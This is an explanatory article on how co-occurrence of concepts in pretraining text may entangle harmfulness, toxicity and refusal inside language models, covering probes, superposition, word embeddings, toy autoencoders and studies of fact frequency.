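# How co-occurrence in pretraining data ties safety-relevant concepts together inside language models

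## What does it mean for two concepts to be entangled inside a language model?

Two concepts are entangled inside a language model when they overlap there, even though people can tell them apart. For example, a careful reader judges the danger in a request separately from the rudeness of its wording, since many rude people want nothing dangerous and a fraudster may be polite. But a language model learns about both from text, and where dangerous intentions and rude words often appear together, pretraining does less to separate the two concepts. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests might then also teach it to refuse rude but harmless ones, or to let polite but dangerous ones through. Researchers have not settled how often this happens or how much of it is caused by the pretraining text.

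### From text to directions

A language model is a neural network, a program in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as adjusting these weights when the model makes mistakes.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The smaller of the two models in *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on openly released models, was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a base model, which has broad knowledge but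 is not specialized for any task. Developers then fine-tune the base model on smaller, selected datasets. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers either show it examples of such requests paired with refusals, or use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

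Each layer of a language model produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the token's representation at that layer. One of the two Olmo 3 models has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the other has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120. The last token's vector can include information from all the tokens before it, so researchers often use it to represent the whole text.

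A single number in the list seldom means anything by itself. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised the view that networks store concepts as directions instead. For example, moving a representation along one direction could make the text it encodes more or less formal, whatever the text is about. The paper also showed that small networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap somewhat, which it calls superposition. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the view that concepts are directions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

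The simplest way to find a direction for harmfulness needs two sets of texts, one harmful and one harmless. The researcher runs both through the model, records the representation of each text at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

direction = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless) ÷ length of that difference

The division scales the result to length 1. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses this formula, with 450 requests on each side, to compute a "refusal direction."

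The other common method trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes a representation *h* and computes a score:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, the dot means "multiply the matching numbers and add up the products", and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until harmful texts score above zero and harmless ones below. The direction is given by *w*. The two methods can give different directions for the same texts, because the subtraction uses only the averages while the probe uses whatever helps sort the examples. A probe's accuracy also depends on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues cite a model that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes for "black or white piece" were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%.

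Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016 (1/√4,096), so a value near zero is expected by chance, but a value of 0.2 needs an explanation. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions that the training objective does not fix these angles. Stretching the space of representations and undoing the stretch at the output would change the cosines but leave the predictions the same. In practice, ordinary angles often track meaning reasonably well, though this is not guaranteed.

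### Harm, abuse, subject and manner

Harmfulness is whether fulfilling a request, or spreading a text, would help to cause harm. Toxicity is rude, hateful or abusive wording, whatever the subject. Topic is what a text is about, and tone is its manner, including politeness, formality and emotion. The table shows how freely these four properties can vary.

| Text | Harmful? | Toxic? | Topic | Tone |
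|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you kindly help me write to pensioners, posing as their bank, to ask for their passwords?" | Yes | No | Banking | Courteous |
| "That referee is a brainless clown, and so are you." | Hardly | Yes | Football | Angry |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | No | No | Computing | Neutral |
| "The siege lasted eight months, and thousands starved." | No | No | War | Detached |

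Toxicity and harmfulness can vary independently, but some of the correlation between them is real, since a sustained campaign of abuse does harm people. No training method should remove that part of the correlation.

Researchers have usually measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free scoring service. Its *How it Works* page defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) points out that the annotators whose labels underlie the scores could mark a comment as toxic for its rudeness alone or its expected effect alone, although the public definition requires both. It also points out that the service scores short texts without their context. Jigsaw, the Google unit that owns the service, will shut it down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

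The word "toxic" also has a second use. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) apply it to web pages with harmful intent, even if the wording is civil, and call a page "topical" if it discusses a dangerous subject without promoting harm. Clinical guidelines on eating disorders are topical, and a site that encourages anorexia is toxic. They estimated that 2.1–4.1% of pages in the web collections they examined were harmful and 3.4–10.6% were topical. When they ran Perspective API over pages that experts had labelled by hand, it caught 51% of the harmful ones, and a fifth of the pages it flagged were not harmful by their definition. Jigsaw built the tool for abusive comments, so these errors are unsurprising, but they show that a measure of wording can be a poor substitute for a measure of harm.

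Refusal is something a model does, not a property of the text it reads. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) counts a response as a full refusal when the model says it will not answer or only offers an alternative, and as a partial refusal when the model mixes refusing with answering. Only the first text in the table calls for a refusal. *XSTest* pairs "kill a Python process" with "kill a person" to detect over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, usually those that resemble harmful ones.

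### Overlap, readout and intervention

Researchers use "entangled" for at least three different findings.

- **Overlapping directions.** The directions for two concepts are not perpendicular. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a concept as its largest cosine with any other concept, ignoring the sign. They ignore it because a cosine near −1 also ties two concepts together: if politeness were the exact opposite of harmfulness, every courtesy would make a request look safer.
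- **A mixed readout.** A probe, or any other measure meant for one concept, also responds to another.
- **A spillover.** An intervention on one concept changes another. The usual intervention is steering, which adds a direction to the model's representations, or removes one, while it runs.

A measurement can mix two concepts even when the model stores them separately. Suppose a model represents harmfulness and rudeness at right angles, with harmfulness on the horizontal axis of a graph and rudeness on the vertical. A polite, harmless text sits at (0, 0) and a rude, harmful one at (1, 1). If a researcher collects only these two kinds of text and subtracts the average of the first from the average of the second, the result is (1, 1), which scales to a unit vector of about (0.71, 0.71). The researcher takes this for the harmfulness direction. But a polite fraud letter, at (1, 0), and a harmless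 insult to a referee, at (0, 1), both score 0.71 on it, even though only the letter is harmful.

More careful training of the probe does not necessarily help. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a case that should be easy. The representation holds two concepts in separate coordinates, and the coordinates for the wanted concept are enough to classify every example correctly. The probe is trained to maximise its margin, the distance between its dividing line and the nearest examples. If the unwanted concept also separates those nearest examples, training makes the probe use that concept too, because doing so widens the margin, even though it does not improve accuracy. In their illustration, a probe for gender also uses profession. Perfect accuracy therefore does not prove that a probe detects only the concept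 it was trained to detect.

Two concepts can also have overlapping directions and still be read separately. If harmfulness points along (1, 0) and rudeness along (0.5, 0.87), their cosine similarity is 0.5. A readout along (0.87, −0.5) gives 0.87 for harmfulness and zero for rudeness. The model's later layers can use such a readout as easily as a researcher can. If they read rudeness along (0, 1), a push along the harmfulness direction will not change that reading, so overlapping directions do not have to produce a spillover.

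Spillovers can occur without the other two, as Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through two small models. A probe for each concept predicted its own concept well and the rest no better than chance. They also used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few learned features, and most of these features tracked only one concept. Yet turning up the best feature for a concept also changed other concepts. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the combined effect on all the others. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.84 across methods and models, so the side effects together outweighed the intended effect. Turning up two features at once gave almost exactly the sum of their separate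 effects, so the features did not interfere with one another. The sentences were artificial and none of the four concepts had to do with safety, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety-relevant concepts. But the result still shows that being able to read a concept separately does not guarantee that it can be changed without affecting others.

One reason for a spillover is that the model computes one concept from another. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. Steering harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction made models treat them as harmful and refuse them. Steering along the refusal direction also produced refusals, but when the researchers asked whether the request could cause harm, the models generally still answered no. Here the spillover runs mostly from harmfulness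 to refusal, which cosine similarity doesn't capture because it is symmetric.

### Where a correlation can enter

The obvious source of entanglement is the pretraining text. Co-occurrence measures how often two words or concepts appear in the same stretch of text, compared with how often they would by chance. If one page in 50 is abusive and one in 100 is about weapons, chance alone would make one page in 5,000 both. If one in 500 is both, the pair is ten times as common as chance predicts. Counting names is laborious but straightforward. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms and counted a co-occurrence whenever two of them appeared in the same training sequence. They studied facts, such as countries and their capitals, and left looser associations, such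 as the one between pilots and men, for later work. Harmfulness is even harder to count because it is not a word, so researchers need a classifier to identify it, and the classifier's mistakes carry over into the count.

Safety-training data can add a correlation that the pretraining text never had. If most of the harmful requests in it happen to be blunt, or contain the word "kill", then bluntness or "kill" predicts refusal as well as harm does. The wording of the refusals matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the statement of refusal from the rationale for it. One experiment put example answers in the prompt instead of the training data. Examples containing the statement led models to refuse harmless questions, while examples with only the rationale let them explain how to kill a Python process.

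The entanglement can also come from the researcher's own test data, as in the squared-paper example. The 450 harmful requests in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* come from AdvBench, a collection written for attacks on safety-trained models, and the 450 harmless ones come from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The two sets differ in subject and phrasing as well as in harm, and subtracting one set's average from the other's keeps all of these differences. *False Sense of Security* (2025), which reports that probes for malicious requests fail to generalise, includes a useful check, which is to paraphrase an instruction without changing its meaning and see whether the probe still classifies it the same way.

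Suppose someone finds a cosine of 0.4 between the directions for harmfulness and rudeness in a finished chat model. Any of these sources could account for it. A test set with equal numbers of every combination of harmful or harmless and rude or civil would largely rule out the test data. Repeating the measurement on the base model would show whether the overlap existed before safety training. Even an overlap in the base model would not prove that co-occurrence in the pretraining text caused it, because superposition forces some directions together and the two concepts share some meaning. A high co-occurrence count in the text does not prove that the model merges the concepts either. Mueller and colleagues note that two concepts that always appear together are inseparable without further assumptions, but that a few exceptions can in theory be enough to recover them separately. Showing that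 co-occurrence is the cause requires changing the text and retraining the model. Without that, there is only a correlation between two sets of measurements, and Lee and colleagues still list whether co-occurrence causes linear representations to form as an open problem.

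## How does co-occurrence in text turn into overlap inside the model?

Co-occurrence turns into overlap mainly when a model has too little room to store every concept separately. Two concepts that usually appear together can then share a direction with little loss of accuracy, because the model goes wrong only on texts that contain one without the other. Researchers have proved parts of this account for simple models of single words, and experiments on small networks support it for compressed lists of words. The evidence in large language models is indirect.

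### From word counts to word vectors

The usual measure of co-occurrence is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, introduced as a measure of association between words. It puts the comparison with chance on a logarithmic scale:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability of finding both words in the same stretch of text, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of finding each. PMI is zero when the words are independent, positive when they appear together more often than they would by chance, and negative when they appear together less often. If "abuse" and "weapons" appear on the same page ten times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3.

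Word2vec, a program from 2013, learns a vector for each word, called a word embedding. It moves a window along the text and collects pairs of a word and one of its neighbours. Every word has one vector, *w*, for when it is the central word and another, *c*, for when it is a neighbour. For each real pair, training raises the dot product *w* · *c*. It also lowers the dot product of the same *w* with the *c* vectors of *k* randomly drawn words.

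The program never computes PMI, but Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that this procedure ends up there. Take one pair and call its dot product *x*. The upward push is the number of times the pair occurs, multiplied by σ(−x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The downward push is *k* times the number of times chance would produce the pair, multiplied by σ(x). Training settles where the two pushes are equal. Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, that point is

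e^x = (actual count) ÷ (k × count expected by chance), so *w* · *c* = PMI − log *k*

With *k* = 5, a word pair that occurs ten times as often as chance predicts gets a dot product of log 2, or 0.69. The shifted PMI values form a table with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Word2vec factorises this table, or writes it as a product of two smaller ones.

The dot product in the proof is between a word and a neighbour, so it doesn't directly give the similarity of two words. Two words get similar vectors when their rows in the table are similar, which means that they appear near the same words. "Grenade" and "landmine" may seldom share a sentence, but both appear near "explode" and "soldier". Levy and Goldberg thought this was the intuitive reason why similar words get similar vectors, though they knew of no formal proof. An insult and a threat could likewise get similar vectors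 because both appear in angry posts, even if few posts contain both.

The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for each dot product to take a value independently of the others. Levy and Goldberg trained on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and vectors of 100 to 1,000 dimensions, which is far too few for that. With *k* = 1, word2vec missed the best possible score by 31% at 100 dimensions and by 7% at 1,000. The errors are uneven because the training objective penalizes a mistake on a frequent pair more than one on a rare pair.

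*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from a result about a table that is nearly the same as the PMI table. The table is a sum of patterns (its eigenvectors), each with a strength (its eigenvalue). A word-embedding model with *d* dimensions learns the *d* strongest patterns and loses the rest, so two words that differ only in a weak pattern get almost the same vector.

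The theory's clearest example is the months of the year. How often two months appear together depends almost entirely on the interval between them, and the strongest patterns in a table of these co-occurrences are a sine wave and a cosine wave over the year. Plotting one wave against the other gives a circle, so the theory predicts that the twelve month vectors lie on a circle in calendar order. This circle appears both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model. Similar calculations predict an open curve for historical years and a rough map for the American states. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry and uses it to derive the spherical arrangement of celestial objects that others had found in language models.

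Nobody has suggested that harmfulness and toxicity have a symmetry of this kind, but the theory also covers concepts that are not words, which is more useful for safety. Many words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more with "December" and "beach" more with "August". Karkada and colleagues model the season as a hidden variable that makes each word more likely near its own time of year, and show that the PMI of two words then depends only on how far apart their seasons are. Because so many words are seasonal, the circle remains even when every sentence containing two months is deleted. Harmful intent is also a hidden variable that makes many words more likely. By the same reasoning, it should leave a strong pattern in the table, and if rude wording makes many of the same words more likely, the two patterns should overlap. This is an extrapolation, and no one has worked it out for harmful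 text.

Word2vec is also not a language model, since it ignores word order and gives a word the same vector everywhere. Two theoretical papers extend the factorisation result to next-token prediction. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) finds that the vectors of two contexts align during training when similar sets of words can follow them, regardless of how often each word does. A separate, smaller part of the solution encodes the frequencies. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives the geometry of words and contexts by factorising a table that records which words can follow which contexts. By this analysis, making a combination rarer without eliminating it would barely change the geometry. The analysis assumes that any context can be given any vector, and it follows training to its limit. That limit probably doesn't describe an actual pretraining run,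 because most long contexts in real text occur only once.

### When correlated features separate and when they merge

Word embeddings show that co-occurrence counts shape geometry, but they are weaker evidence on whether a network with more concepts than dimensions will keep two correlated concepts apart. Elhage and colleagues tested this with toy networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. Each feature is a number that measures how strongly some property is present, and it is usually zero. To correlate features, the researchers made them switch on and off together, while their exact values still varied independently.

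With two correlated pairs and two dimensions, the partners in each pair ended up at right angles, which reduces interference. If two features overlap, reading one picks up some of the other, and this causes errors only when the other is present. Features that always appear together would interfere every time, so a feature causes less error if it overlaps with one that is usually absent. The same thing happened in a larger network with two groups of ten correlated features and ten dimensions. The network as a whole was in superposition, but the features within each group were nearly perpendicular.

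When the researchers put three pairs of correlated features into two dimensions, the features could not all be at right angles to each other. The six features instead formed a hexagon, with the two members of each pair side by side. If features must interfere, it is better for a feature to raise the reading of one that is probably present than to lower it. Features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions, because it is better to lower the reading of a feature that is absent than to raise it.

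When the network had even less room, it merged paired features, storing only their sum, (a + b)/√2, and dropping their difference, (a − b)/√2. The number of pairs that merged depended on how often the features were active. None of the three pairs merged when features were active less than about 5% of the time, one merged between roughly 5% and 15%, and all three merged between 25% and 50%. After a merger, no later computation can recover which of the two features was present, because the network no longer stores that information. A merger is therefore much worse than storing the features as two directions at a narrow angle, which a suitable readout can still tell apart.

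So correlation can push two directions apart or pull them together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), concludes that the outcome depends on the distribution of the features and the training objective, not on correlation alone. It also describes how two independent features that share one dimension can end up pointing in the same direction, provided that both matter and neither is rare. Random starting weights can also lead several features to share a neuron, even when the network has enough neurons for each to have its own.

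### How interference can help

The toy features came in separate bundles, but in real text the frequencies of thousands of words rise and fall together with a few broad subjects, such as war, sport or politics. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that these broader correlations can make overlap between features useful.

They built a test case in which the correlations are real and the features are known. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and cut it into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. For each chunk they recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words it contained, leaving out words such as "the". A chunk thus becomes a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, known as a bag of words because it discards order and repetition. About 1.6 million such lists served as training data for an autoencoder, a network that compresses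 its input to *m* numbers and reconstructs it from them. Each word *i* has a vector *w*ᵢ of length *m*. The compressed representation is the sum of the vectors of the words present, and the network uses the same vectors to read them back:

reconstruction of word *i* = ReLU( ‖*w*ᵢ‖² *f*ᵢ + Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *f*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ )

Here *f*ᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, the sum runs over all the other words, *b*ᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term is the word's own contribution, called the signal, and the sum is the contribution of the other words in the text, called the interference.

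If words were rare and unrelated, the interference would be noise. The network would do best to keep the overlaps small, give each word a vector of length close to 1, and use a negative *b*ᵢ with the ReLU to cut off the remaining noise. But suppose "Christmas" has a vector with squared length 0.4, and its dot products with "December" and "snow" are both 0.3. In a chunk that contains all three words, the signal contributes 0.4 and the interference from the other two words contributes 0.6, which makes up for the short vector and brings the reconstruction to 1.

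Prieto and colleagues show that this works perfectly when the network has no ReLU and all the variation in the data lies along at most *m* patterns. The best network then projects the data onto those patterns, and the interference on word *i* equals (1 − ‖*w*ᵢ‖²) *f*ᵢ. The contributions from the other words add up to exactly the missing amount when word *i* is present and cancel when it is absent. Real text only approximately meets the condition on patterns, so some error remains. In the example, a chunk with "December" and "snow" but no "Christmas" would still give 0.6. A negative constant can remove some of that false reading, but it also lowers the reading when "Christmas" is present.

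The arrangement also reduces the penalty from weight decay, which most training procedures apply to the sum of the squared weights. If a network filters out interference, each of the *d* features it represents needs a vector of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about *d*. If it projects onto *m* patterns instead, they add up to exactly *m*. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sum is about 10,000 in the first case and 200 in the second. A tight bottleneck, meaning an *m* far below *d*, therefore favours overlap both because it leaves no room for separate directions and because weight decay penalises shared directions much less.

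The experiments fit this account. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. With 800 dimensions the clusters weakened, but adding weight decay restored them. The months again formed a circle, since January appears with February and December more often than with August. "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they accompany, and "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled when added together, so a text that only lists the months does not produce a false "Christmas". A linear readout recovered the months almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect), although no two month vectors were perpendicular.

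In a smaller experiment, twelve artificial features with the same circular correlations lay on a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, they formed opposite pairs like those Elhage and colleagues had seen. With twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The months in the Wikipedia network also became nearly perpendicular as the number of dimensions grew, while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered arrangement. So one network can keep some groups of concepts nearly perpendicular while others overlap, partly because some groups occur more often than others.

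The word "Beatles" is the example most relevant to safety. The network barely reconstructed it when it was the only word in a chunk. In ordinary chunks the network did well, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the chunks that mention "Beatles". The network had learned to recognise the word largely from the words that appear with it. If a language model stored harmful intent in the same way, it would detect the intent well in its usual contexts and poorly elsewhere, for instance in a courteous letter with no violent or abusive words. Prieto and colleagues note more generally in a footnote that when the correlations in new data differ from those in training, the interference no longer lines up with the signal.

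However, a meaningful shape can have causes other than co-occurrence. The same team trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated, but the network still arranged them as a map because coordinates are useful for the task. Likewise, a language model might place two safety-relevant concepts close together because it uses both in its computations.

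The autoencoder is also a very simplified model of language. It cannot distinguish a text about preventing a bombing from one about carrying it out if both use the same words. Its encoder and decoder share their weights, unlike the layers of a language model. There is also no general rule yet for when filtering or helpful interference will dominate.

### Weapons and harmful intent in one dimension

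Suppose 10% of documents are about weapons, 10% have harmful intent, and 8% have both properties. If the properties were independent, 1% of documents would have both, so the PMI is log 8, or about 2.1. The variance of a yes-or-no property with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for each property here. Their covariance is the joint rate minus the rate expected by chance, or 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07. The correlation is therefore 0.07/0.09, or about 0.78.

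Now let a model store both properties in a single dimension. The best choice is their sum, (topic + harm)/√2, which has a variance of 0.09 + 0.07 = 0.16. Their difference has a variance of 0.09 − 0.07 = 0.02, and the model loses it. It has kept 0.16 of a total of 0.18, or 89%. The loss falls entirely on the exceptions:

| Document | Share of documents | Share after rebalancing | Harmfulness read from the shared dimension |
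|---|---|---|---|
| About weapons, harmful | 8% | 5% | 1 |
| About weapons, harmless | 2% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Harmful, not about weapons | 2% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Neither | 88% | 85% | 0 |

The model gives a history of the rifle and a fraudulent letter to pensioners the same reading, halfway between harmless and harmful. Each of these exceptions adds a squared error of 0.25 for the topic and 0.25 for the harm. They make up 4% of documents, so the average error is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, the same as before, and a developer who looked only at this average would think the model is nearly always right.

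A second dimension would remove the error, but the network may use it for another property instead. A linear network uses its dimensions for the patterns with the most variance. An unrelated property that occurs in about 2% of documents has a variance of 0.02, so any unrelated property more common than that would get the dimension first.

In the third column, only 5% of documents have both properties, though each property still occurs in 10%. The PMI falls to log 5, or 1.6, and the correlation to 0.04/0.09 = 0.44. The shared dimension now has a variance of 0.13, and the difference has a variance of 0.05. Leaving out a second dimension therefore loses two and a half times as much variance as before, and an unrelated property would have to occur in more than 5% of documents to be a better use of that dimension.

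But the last column does not change, because a model with only one dimension for the two properties reads a harmless weapons document as 0.5 harmful in either mix. Rebalancing makes the distinction more useful to the model, but the reading does not improve until the distinction is useful enough for the model to store. Until then, the average error rises because there are more exceptions. Real networks are not linear and real concepts are not simply present or absent, so the change may be less abrupt in practice.

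### Why a large model may still separate the two

The choice in this example may never arise in a large model. A representation in a modern model has thousands of dimensions, and superposition lets it hold more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues review a proof that the number of features one fixed linear readout can handle grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided that only a few features are present at once. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of the number of features present together. So a large model probably has room for "about weapons" and "harmful" as separate features, and the toy experiments suggest that, when there is room, keeping features perpendicular matters most for those that often appear together.

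The training objective also rewards the distinction in a way the example leaves out. A language model has to predict the next token, not reconstruct a list of a document's properties, and a museum catalogue of rifles continues differently from a plan for an attack. If 2% of documents were harmless ones about weapons, and they were of average length, they would contain nearly 120 billion tokens in a training set the size of the smaller Olmo 3 model's, so even a small improvement in predicting each token would add up.

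A language model can revise a word's representation based on context, whereas a word embedding is fixed. "May" is both a month and a verb, and word2vec represents both with one vector. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle of months inside a language model became rounder from layer to layer. Later layers might similarly separate a rifle in a museum from a rifle in a threat, even if the two start out with similar representations.

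The directions still may not be perpendicular, because weight decay favors overlap. In the autoencoder, it restored the clusters even when there was more room. A large model will therefore most likely represent the two concepts with directions less than a right angle apart. These directions hold enough information to separate the concepts, but the rest of the model may not use it. If every weapons request in training is harmful, training doesn't push the model to use that information.

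### Tests on trained language models

Two of the works in this section track concepts through the training of actual language models, and both suggest that co-occurrence counts are only part of the explanation. None of the works in this section measures harmfulness, toxicity or refusal.

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) changed the pretraining text and measured how this affected the models' concepts. They trained 40 small models with the same design and 310 million parameters each. Some were trained only on English, and the rest on English plus one of eight other languages, such as Chinese, Persian or German. Separately trained models can store the same information in rotated form, so the researchers first rotated one model's representations to match the other's on 3,000 common words. Then they recorded where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 scales, such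 as white to red or individualism to collectivism.

Two English-only models that are identical except for their random seed, which sets things like the starting weights, also differ somewhat, so the researchers subtracted this difference. The remainder was above zero in all 32 comparisons, which paired each of the eight languages with four sets of controls. The controls matched either the amount of English or the total amount of training, and used either the same English documents or different ones. The shift already appeared at the first saved checkpoint. It was largest in the middle layers and close to zero in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer.

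This is an intervention on pretraining data, which most of the evidence on entanglement lacks, but it doesn't isolate co-occurrence as the cause. In one set of comparisons, both models trained on the same English documents for the same number of steps, so the counts of English word pairs were essentially the same, yet the concepts still moved. Counts within English can't explain that, so something in the other language must. Mukherjee and colleagues list three possible causes without choosing among them: differences in word meaning, differences in co-occurrence across languages, and competition between meanings for the same parameters.

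The size of the shift also depends on the measure. Positions on the 50 scales moved clearly, but the lists of each concept's 25 nearest neighbours changed barely more than they would have with a new random seed. The researchers ran each bilingual condition only once and did not check whether the models' output changed. The pretraining mix seems to affect how concepts relate to one another, even when the text about those concepts stays the same.

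The other study, *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), examines how long co-occurrence counts remain a good guide during training. The training data are transcripts of adults talking with children, with notes on what is happening in the scene. The researchers gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model has to learn from the text that "book" in the notes and "book" in speech are connected.

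They measured the connection for 100 nouns. The spoken word "book" should be easier to predict if the notes mention a book than if they mention a toy. The word's grounding gain is the difference in surprisal between the two cases, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the word. For each noun, they counted the 512-token stretches of training text that contained both of its tokens. At every checkpoint, they calculated the share of the variation in grounding gain between nouns that the logarithm of this count explained.

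The counts explained a growing share early in training, but that share then fell while the average gain kept rising. This happened in transformers, the design behind most current language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. It also happened when images replaced the written notes. In an older design, the LSTM, the counts explained a growing share throughout training, but the gain hardly rose. The LSTM learned the co-occurrences without turning them into useful predictions.

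Wu and colleagues also found that attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, do this in the transformer. Some heads in the middle layers carry information from the word in the notes to the position just before the spoken word. After 20,000 training steps, switching these heads off raised the surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads changed it only to 4.76.

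The falling share means that co-occurrence counts become a worse predictor of what a model has learned as training goes on. Nouns with low counts may have caught up with the others, in which case the counts would no longer explain the differences between nouns, even if all the learning came from co-occurrence. If safety-relevant concepts behave in the same way, a high co-occurrence count for weapons and harm would be better evidence about a model early in pretraining than about a finished one.

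## Does a concept that appears more often get a cleaner representation?

A concept that appears more often usually gets a cleaner representation, but the best evidence comes from facts such as capital cities, not from concepts such as harmfulness. In the main experiment on toxicity, models pretrained on some toxic text were easier to detoxify afterwards, which the researchers took as a sign of a cleaner representation. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though, because even a common concept may almost always appear alongside another one.

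### Facts that appear more often

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the number of times a model reads a fact predicts how simply the model stores it. They took 24 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, each with a list of subjects and objects. They call a relation linear if a single formula turns the representation of any subject into that of its object:

object ≈ *W* · subject + *b*

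In "Miles Davis plays the", the subject's vector comes from the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer. The object's vector is the one the final layer uses to predict "trumpet". *W*, a table of numbers, and *b*, a vector, are the same for every musician. To find *W*, the researchers measured how small changes in the subject's vector changed the object's vector in eight examples, then averaged the results.

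Merullo and colleagues judged each formula mainly by its causality score, the share of edits made with the formula that worked. For example, they used the formula to edit the representation of "Miles Davis" so that the model would name another musician's instrument, such as the guitar. A second score, faithfulness, is the share of subjects for which the formula and the model give the same answer. They trusted it less because it is also high when a model gives the same answer for nearly every subject, as models often do early in training.

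The team reconstructed the training batches for two OLMo models in their original order, so they could count how often each pair had appeared in the same sequence by each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They had no record of the batches for a third model, GPT-J, so they counted how often pairs appeared in the same document instead.

A relation's average co-occurrence count correlated with its causality score at 0.82. The counts of subjects alone and objects alone correlated less strongly, at 0.66 and 0.59. Causality averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training made no difference. Some relations became linear with fewer examples, but stars and their constellations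 co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The larger OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, yet the relation's causality score was only 0.44, so a model can answer correctly without representing the relation linearly.

The link between frequency and a clean representation is weaker for individual facts. Merullo and colleagues trained a second program to estimate counts from the scores, then tested it on relations left out of its training. Its estimates of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. Its estimates of how often a particular subject and object appeared together were barely better than guessing the average.

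Text that pairs "France" with "Paris" gives the model more evidence for a fact, while text that pairs weapons with harmful intent gives it more evidence that the two are the same thing. The thresholds count examples of one fact, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much text it takes to separate two concepts. The study also covered only factual relations, so it gives no threshold for harmfulness or toxicity.

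### A weaker correlation in a newer model

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this work on the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 28 relations. Faithfulness correlated more strongly with the object's own frequency (0.57) than with co-occurrence (0.46), and only weakly with the subject's frequency (0.14). The replication wasn't exact, because the paper used faithfulness instead of causality, correlated ranks instead of values, counted pairs in whole documents, and included looser associations, such as the religion that a name suggests.

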